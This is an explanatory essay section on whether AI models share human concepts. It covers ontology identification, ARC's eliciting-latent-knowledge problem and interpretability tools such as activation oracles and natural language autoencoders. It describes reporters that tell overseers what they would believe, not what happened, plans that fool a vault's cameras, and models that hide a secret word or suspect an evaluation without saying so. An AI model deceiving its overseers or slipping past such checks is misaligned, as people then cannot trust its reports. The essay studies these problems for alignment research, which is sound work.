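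### Weeds and contraband

Categories that people create for their own purposes are a good test of these ideas. A weed is a plant that someone doesn't want where it is growing. A person can identify a dandelion's species from either its leaf or its root, so the species is a plausible natural latent for the parts of a plant. Neither part shows whether the dandelion is a weed, because the same plant could be a nuisance in a lawn or a crop in a salad grower's field. The essay *Weed or Not Weed?* (2021) points out that what people plant depends on soil and rainfall but also reveals their values.

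"Weed" looks more natural if the observations are about the gardener. Her complaint on Monday and her digging on Tuesday each suggest that she considers the dandelion a weed. Once someone knows that she does, the complaint does little to help them predict the digging. Similarly, a carton of cigarettes has the same contents whether or not it is contraband, but the customs rules and the smuggler's choice of hiding place both give evidence of its status.

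A language model's training text includes many complaints about weeds and reports of smuggling, which gives the model an incentive to learn both categories that a network trained only on photographs of leaves lacks. The paper *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about natural kinds* argues that any category should be studied together with the human aims behind it. On that view, the question of whether "weed" is a natural category is incomplete unless it specifies someone's aims.

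*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to perception in general. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet but not red. The hypothesis is that two systems have similar representations to the extent that they share senses, goals, data and other constraints, and that neither has to be closer to a single best representation.

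The hypothesis explains why some differences persist in capable systems. Most conventionally trained vision networks rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on overall shape, and a network that performs better doesn't necessarily match the brain better. But the hypothesis is also easy to fit to any result after the fact, because researchers can attribute any similarity to shared constraints and any difference to different ones. A fair test would require researchers to predict which change to a network's training will make it more like people.

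### Olah's conjecture

Models' concepts may also become less like people's once models exceed human ability. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger describes a conjecture by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah about how easy models are to understand as they become more capable. Under this conjecture, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. Concepts then become clearer as models approach roughly human ability. Beyond that, Olah expects "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

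The post's evidence for the middle of this curve is that Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image classifier. The final turn towards alien concepts was a guess, and Hubinger warns that the post gives his own interpretation of Olah's views.

Pierucci and colleagues cite the AI researcher Jakub Pachocki's observation that a system can exceed people in some respects and merely differ from them in others, so human ability is not a single point on a scale. If so, a model might use familiar concepts for cooking and unfamiliar ones for protein structure. AlphaZero is the closest thing to a test, but researchers had selected the concepts that grandmasters studied for teachability, so they can't show what most of its concepts are like.

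Olah's conjecture is compatible with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If there is one best representation and people don't have it, the representations in capable models could become more like each other and less like people's.

### Why the concepts found so far look familiar

Interpretability researchers have mostly found recognisable concepts in models, such as deception, grammatical number and famous landmarks. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this apparent evidence for convergence largely reflects how researchers search. They call the scarcity of unfamiliar concepts a "Fermi paradox of distributional semantics", after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any sign of extraterrestrials.

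Many methods can find only concepts that someone has already named. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, on examples labelled with that property. Other methods compare a model's units with a fixed list of visual concepts, or start from a written description of a personality trait. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require predefined concepts, but researchers usually judge SAE features by whether they can label them, and some filters discard features that seem to mix unrelated things.

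The networks' own representations are another source of bias. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that the activations of networks trained on several tasks can look very similar to those of networks trained only on the easy ones. Simple features produce strong signals and can hide harder computations that also matter. The paper compares this to the streetlight effect, in which someone looks for lost keys only where the light is good. This affects the evidence for convergence, because two networks could score as highly similar because their easy features match, even if their other features differ.

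The search-bias argument weakens the case for convergence, but it isn't evidence that alien concepts exist. The same search methods would return familiar results whether such concepts were common or absent. Researchers could instead sample features at random, keep those with consistent effects on the model's behaviour, and count how many of the remaining features people can describe. This would give a better estimate because it would not exclude features for being hard to name.

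### Agreement between models

A feature that appears in two separately trained models is less likely to be an accident of one training run, but people may not share the concept. For example, two language models that split text into the same tokens might both represent where the splits fall, which human readers never notice. Pierucci and colleagues therefore ask separately whether models share a feature and whether people can understand it.

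Pierucci and colleagues describe the Principal Odor Map, a learned representation of scent molecules that predicts the responses of distantly related animal species. This is evidence that the sense of smell has a common structure across many species. But languages differ widely in how easily their speakers can name smells, so people may share much of this structure and still struggle to label a feature that represents part of it.

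Finding that two models' representations match also doesn't establish what either model represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a representation responds to cats and, in poor light, to foxes, it might represent cats and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "cat or dimly lit fox". Two networks that both respond this way would match perfectly under either interpretation. The paper argues that similarity measures based on which activations vary together can't distinguish these interpretations, and recommends examining how a system uses its representations in a task.

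To find out whether people share a model's grouping, researchers have to test people too. They could teach volunteers and a second network the grouping from the same examples, then test both on a category left out of those examples. If only the network passed, the two models would share a grouping that the volunteers had not yet learned.

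## Ontology identification and eliciting latent knowledge

People have to use their own concepts when they give an AI system a goal or ask it a question. If the system represents the world differently, someone has to work out which parts of its representation correspond to the human concepts. Alignment researchers call this task ontology identification. They first studied it for goals and applied it to questions some years later.

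### Goals that lose their meaning

Yudkowsky (2015) asks in *Diamond maximizer* how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given a practically unlimited computer. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition (carbon atoms, each bonded to four others), which avoids the difficulty of defining something like happiness.

Ontology identification is still a hard problem. The essay *Ontology identification* starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory data. A program that predicts the agent's webcam perfectly might contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the part of the program that represents carbon atoms.

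Programmers could try to avoid this by allowing only hypotheses in which the world consists of indivisible atoms. The agent would then know exactly what to count, until it saw evidence of quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis still allowed would be that a giant computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside that computer and would place no value on real diamonds.

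A person in the same position would just decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons. *Ontology identification* calls this step "utility rebinding" and offers no formula for it. The step sometimes requires a choice. Carbon-14 has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and a definition of carbon from before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. The essay compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people can dispute even when they agree about what a chimpanzee's brain can do.

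De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already tried to write down a translation rule. An agent has a goal *U*, defined over the states of an old model of the world, and then adopts a new model. De Blanc looks for a function φ that turns each new state *s* into probabilities for the old states *t*, so that the agent can evaluate the new state by

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \varphi(t \mid s)\,U(t)$$

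The best translation φ lets the agent use either model in place of the other. If the agent translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would have made directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that believes its corridor has four squares. It wants to stand at the right-hand end, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five squares. The best translation from ten computer searches matched the old ends to the new ends and split the middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. Only the right-hand end kept its value of 1, as intended. De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back comes close to recovering it,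 but the middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time. This would matter if the agent's goal involved the inner squares.

This method requires both models to be written as explicit lists of states, which a neural network doesn't provide. It also compares states only by their effects and sensor readings, so it can't distinguish two states that match on both.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

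Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) framed the problem in terms of questions rather than goals in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor receives camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve of.

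Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor may have had to represent the fact that the camera would no longer show the room. Christiano and colleagues want to elicit this latent knowledge. They add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

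"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes in its main example that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. An honest reporter would find the point that contains the diamond and check which of the person's options it falls under.

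They call this reporter the direct translator. The alternative is the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the predicted footage and works out what a person would conclude from them. In symbols,

$$\text{direct translator} = A(T(\mathbf{z})), \qquad \text{human simulator} = A(H(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{a}))$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the predictor's internal state, $\mathbf{v}$ is the footage and $\mathbf{a}$ is the sequence of actions. *T* translates the predictor's variables into human ones, *H* is a person's way of drawing conclusions, and *A* extracts the answer.

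People can label only the cases they understand, and in those cases what they would believe matches what happened. The human simulator and the direct translator therefore give the same answers throughout training and have the same loss. Any mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people mislabel 1% of the cases, a perfect simulator scores 100% and a perfect translator scores 99%. The two reporters give different answers later, when the system finds a plan that would fool people.

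Better labels help only up to a point. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. A human operator exploits one of them and labels the case correctly, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. Simulating that observer gives the wrong answer, but simulating an observer who checks all hundred gives the right one. AI assistants could teach people about more weaknesses, but the problem would remain for anything the predictor had learned that neither people nor their assistants knew.

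Christiano and colleagues also consider giving people the best predictive model that a computer search can find. But that model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so a person who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still not know how to answer the question.

If the predictor has its own variable for diamonds, *T* may only have to read that variable. Otherwise *T* has to build the concept from the variables the predictor does have, which might describe atoms, or large-scale social patterns without reference to individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which nobody would recognise the predictor's variables as abstractions. They use "ontology identification" for the special case in which finding *T* is the main difficulty, and they were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved.

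### A variable for diamonds and replicas

A simple mismatch can arise from a spanning feature. Suppose that one of the predictor's variables is active whenever the pedestal holds a real diamond or a perfect replica. A reporter could read this variable as "diamond present". Here are some made-up numbers of cases:

| | Real diamond | Replica | Neither | Reporter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 600 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
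| Later use | 350 | 150 | 500 | 85% |
| Reporter's answer | Yes | Yes | No | |

In later use, the variable is active in 500 cases, and 30% of those are replicas. The reporter is therefore wrong in 30% of the cases where it answers yes, or 15% of all cases, and it misses every replica. Including replicas in the training data wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the reporter would still have scored 100% if the replicas had fooled the people who labelled them.

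This reporter reads the predictor's own variable and has no model of what people believe, so it isn't a human simulator. It has just translated a broad concept with a narrow word, like the label "bridges" on a feature that responds to all crossings. The variable could be a good shared abstraction, "something that looks like a diamond on camera", which may be all that a network trained to predict footage needs.

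Using other variables could fix the translation. Suppose the predictor also has a variable for "someone has swapped the object". A reporter that answers yes only if the diamond variable is active and the swap variable is not would get all 1,000 later cases right, if every replica got there by a swap. But the swap variable was never active in training, so this reporter scored the same as the one that uses only the diamond variable, and any preference for simplicity favours the wrong one. A single correctly labelled swap would distinguish them, and the human operator in the vault could provide it by carrying out a swap and reporting it.

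If every variable has the same value for a diamond as for a replica, no reporter can distinguish them, because the same input always gives the same answer. At best, it could say yes with 70% confidence. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count this as a failure to elicit knowledge, since they require the model to know that its answer is wrong.

Whether the predictor keeps track of the swap probably depends on what it has to predict. If some of the training footage shows a jeweller testing the stone, then whether the stone is real affects the footage, and representing this helps the predictor predict it. Adding a sensor that reacts differently to replicas would have the same effect, even if nobody ever looked at its readings. As with natural latents, though, the information may be hard to extract even if the predictor has it.

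### Penalties on the reporter

The training answers can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, so Christiano and colleagues look for differences in how the two work. They propose penalties that should favour the translator, then try to construct a case in which each one fails.

A complexity penalty can favour a translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning and the translator needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes 100 megabytes and a dictionary takes 1% of the predictor's size. The penalty then favours the translator for a one-gigabyte predictor, whose dictionary takes 10 megabytes, but favours the simulator for a one-terabyte predictor, whose dictionary takes 10 gigabytes.

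A translator could need less computation than a simulator because it can reuse the predictor's results about what happened, whereas a simulator has to draw its own conclusions from the footage. A counterexample arises when a person could interpret the training cases without much effort. The simulator then needs only a fixed amount of computation, while the translator may have to consult a large part of a predictor with 10¹³ variables. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less damaging than the others, because someone might still design training cases hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

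One proposal penalises reporters for using variables that come late in the predictor's computation. A reporter that simulates human judgment needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, while one that translates the predictor's knowledge can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. The penalty can fail if a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it is. A reporter that answers yes as soon as either "the diamond is safe" or "people will believe it is safe" becomes certain can finish early by ignoring the theft, so the penalty favours it.

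Another proposal is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors. This should favour the translator, which works with only one, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that produces footage. A simulator can get around the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and producing nonsense otherwise. This check is simple if the predictor is easy to describe, as a simulation of many atoms obeying a few laws would be. People could also compare answers across similar cases to catch a reporter that mentions tampering only when the tampering is visible, but a reporter could learn to give answers that pass the comparison.

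These counterexamples are hypothetical, and Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if it fails in any case they can imagine. That is a reasonable standard for a guarantee, but it is little help in estimating how often the penalties would fail in practice. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

The replica example shows a different weakness. The reporter that interprets one variable as "diamond present" is simple and fast, depends on the details of one predictor, and doesn't have to wait for the predicted footage. It could do well under all the penalties on how the reporter works, because they target reporters that don't use the predictor's concepts. This reporter does use one of those concepts but mislabels it.

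### An argument that safe translation proves too much

Suppose an algorithm could take any set of correctly labelled easy cases and return a reporter guaranteed never to output "yes" when the diamond is missing, and to output "yes" correctly in at least one case outside that set. The reporter may still output "no" when the diamond is there.

People could then add the new case to the easy set, train another predictor and run the algorithm again. Each round keeps the safety guarantee and extends the set. If people can always find suitable predictors, the process stops only when it has covered every case, including ones that nobody has imagined.

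That seems unlikely to be possible, because how a concept should extend to strange cases often depends on what people want from it. A diamond's owner wouldn't mind if it were turned into its mirror image, atom by atom, but a dog changed this way would look healthy and be unable to live on ordinary food. An algorithm that safely extended "the diamond is intact" and "the dog is healthy" to such cases would have to reflect people's values, but its training data would contain only answers to factual questions. An algorithm that could detect when to stop extending a concept would need the same information. By this argument, no algorithm can offer both guarantees from a limited set of easy cases, although nobody has proved it.

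The weakest step is the assumption that a suitable predictor is always available. A simple reporter must be able to extract further correct answers from what the predictor computes, and for some set of cases no such predictor may exist. The process would then stop early, at a point no one had chosen.

The process could also continue forever and achieve little. If the easy set covers 10% of cases and successive rounds add 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, it never covers more than 12%. The argument also depends heavily on the guarantee of perfect safety. If each round instead had an independent 99% chance of adding only correct labels, the chance of no mistakes after 100 rounds would be about 37%.

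A more practical reply is that the reporter doesn't have to answer every question. It could classify the mirror-image dog as unclear, and the system could choose a plan whose result is clear. Christiano and colleagues similarly restrict themselves to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers. Letting the reporter answer "unclear" helps with planning, but someone still has to define what counts as unclear. The reporter has to treat moving a dog across the room as an ordinary change and mirroring it as a strange one, though both are geometrically simple.

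I think the argument is a good reason to distrust any promise of unlimited, perfectly safe translation, but not to distrust a reporter that is usually right about ordinary diamonds.

### Truth under the wrong interpretation

A reporter could also translate honestly but assign the wrong meanings to words. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns something to each of its terms. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, so this kind of truth, called model-theoretic truth, is easy to achieve. If training rewards a reporter only for matching people's answers, the reporter can use "diamond" to refer to any combination of the predictor's variables that was active in the right cases.

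Such combinations are easy to find in a large network. Suppose a predictor has 1,000 variables, each randomly on or off, and people have answered 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three variables. For each choice, the chance that the majority of the three matches all 20 answers is 1 in 1,048,576, so about 158 choices should match by luck.

More answers solve this version of the problem. With 40 answers, the expected number of lucky matches falls to about 0.00015. But more answers don't help with the replica variable, which matches for a reason that holds in every training case. They also don't exclude a human simulator with an extra step, which works out what a person would say and then constructs an interpretation that makes it true.

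One suggested remedy is to train the reporter on the work of interpretability researchers, so that it has to explain particular parts of the predictor and not just answer questions about the vault. Researchers could also follow each variable from the point in training where it first appears. But the reporter would inherit the researchers' mistakes. If it learned from existing feature labels, it might describe a feature for the word "forever" as a feature for eternal states.

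Interventions provide a stronger constraint. If a variable means "diamond present", switching it off should make the predictor forecast what would happen without the diamond. A dictionary that matched by chance would usually fail this test. But the replica variable would pass, because switching it off would empty the pedestal in the predicted footage whichever reading is correct. To distinguish the two readings, researchers would need a situation in which diamonds and replicas have different consequences.

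### Activation oracles

Researchers have since built systems that resemble ARC's reporter. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, trained further to accept another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's hidden instructions, using activations from the conversation that followed
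- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive
- requests to predict the words just before or after the activations

The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the other model's activations to the oracle's own at those positions:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + |\mathbf{h}|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|}$$

$\mathbf{h}$ is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the activation it interprets. Dividing $\mathbf{v}$ by its length and multiplying by the length of $\mathbf{h}$ puts activations from any source on the same scale.

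The question-answering part of this training is close to ARC's baseline, which trains a reporter on questions with known answers in the hope that it generalises. It has a similar weakness, because an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer as any reader of the text would. Researchers call this text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. An oracle that does this is much like the human simulator, but it works from text instead of camera footage.

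Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested oracles on information that wasn't in the text. In one test, other researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, models had learned facts about fictional people, and the oracle received activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name. Oracles for three open models got about 14% of the facts right, up from about 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku got 35%.

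Text inversion alone can't explain these results, so the oracles must be using other information in the activations. But they are wrong most of the time on both tests. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guess because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty.

The tests don't show how an oracle would handle a spanning concept, because the right answers were familiar things like "moon" or "pizza". An oracle that read the replica variable could answer "diamond" and score perfectly on every test in which the diamond was real.

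The wording of a question can also hide the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. It presents the two options in both orders and averages the results to correct for a bias toward the last option. But suppose the model's own category is "artificial-looking text", which covers tests, textbook exercises and some fiction. The oracle would still have to choose one of the two options, and neither would reveal the broader category.

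Oracles can also fail on particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such failures in oracles trained on activations from models that had learned not to reveal a word. An oracle's failure to report a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement with a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written explanation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the explanation alone. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

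$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } |\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}|^2}{\text{average of } |\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}|^2}$$

$\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first train them on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same explanations. This raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the work, reports that the explanations become more informative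 as the reconstructions improve.

An explanation can score well without meaning what it appears to mean. If the verbalizer always wrote "egg" for the diamond variable, the reconstructor could learn to turn "egg" back into the right activation, because the two models only have to use words consistently with each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires an explanation to be readable or related to the activation's content. They rely on the early training on summaries, and on a penalty for the verbalizer drifting too far, to keep the words close to their usual meanings.

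The researchers also checked for private codes by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and reordering their points. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to depend mostly on the words' ordinary meanings. This makes a private code such as "egg" unlikely, but an explanation could still say "diamond" for a variable that also covers replicas, because translating "diamond" into French keeps the error.

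The score can be high even when an explanation omits an important distinction. Suppose the activation is (0, 0) for an empty pedestal, (4, 0.5) for a real diamond and (4, −0.5) for a replica, and that half the cases are empty, a quarter are real and a quarter are replicas. If the verbalizer writes "diamond" for both objects and the reconstructor returns (4, 0), the average squared error is 0.125. The total variance is 4.125, so the score is about 0.97. This is far higher than the score of any of the actual systems, although the explanation doesn't distinguish real diamonds from replicas, which is the distinction that matters to the diamond's owner. The example leaves out the rescaling that gives all actual activations the same length.

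Editing explanations provides better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hidden clue that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, reconstructed the activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they steered it with a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer, so the explanation had probably captured something the model used to choose.

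The method is less reliable in other cases. When researchers replaced a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse", steering worked about half the time. The explanations also contain many false details. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records described a particular Korean source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often correct, as were claims that recurred over several tokens. These errors of detail are a problem for features that span human categories, because researchers often need to know whether a theme such as "diamonds" is slightly too narrow.

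Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the explanations to detect when Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. The explanations mentioned evaluation more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. It may therefore respond to evaluation as a topic as well as to the model's belief that it is being evaluated, an ambiguity that also affects the "deception" features. Human graders agreed with the automated grader about the content of 97% of 186 explanations, but this agreement doesn't show that the explanations describe the model accurately.

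Judging explanations by whether they seem sensible would penalize unfamiliar concepts, as it does with feature labels. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of an explanation about dogs for an activation from a baking recipe. The paper calls this explanation implausible but not false, because the underlying computation could conceivably involve dogs.

Researchers could test translation directly by planting in a model a concept that spans separate human categories and whose scope they know. They could train the model on stories set in an invented world where real gems and perfect fakes always have the same consequences, then swap activations to confirm that it uses one representation for both. An oracle or a verbalizer would pass if it described that representation as "a gem or a perfect fake". If it wrote only "gem", the researchers could compare its score with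 its error on the fakes to see how much it can mistranslate and still score well.
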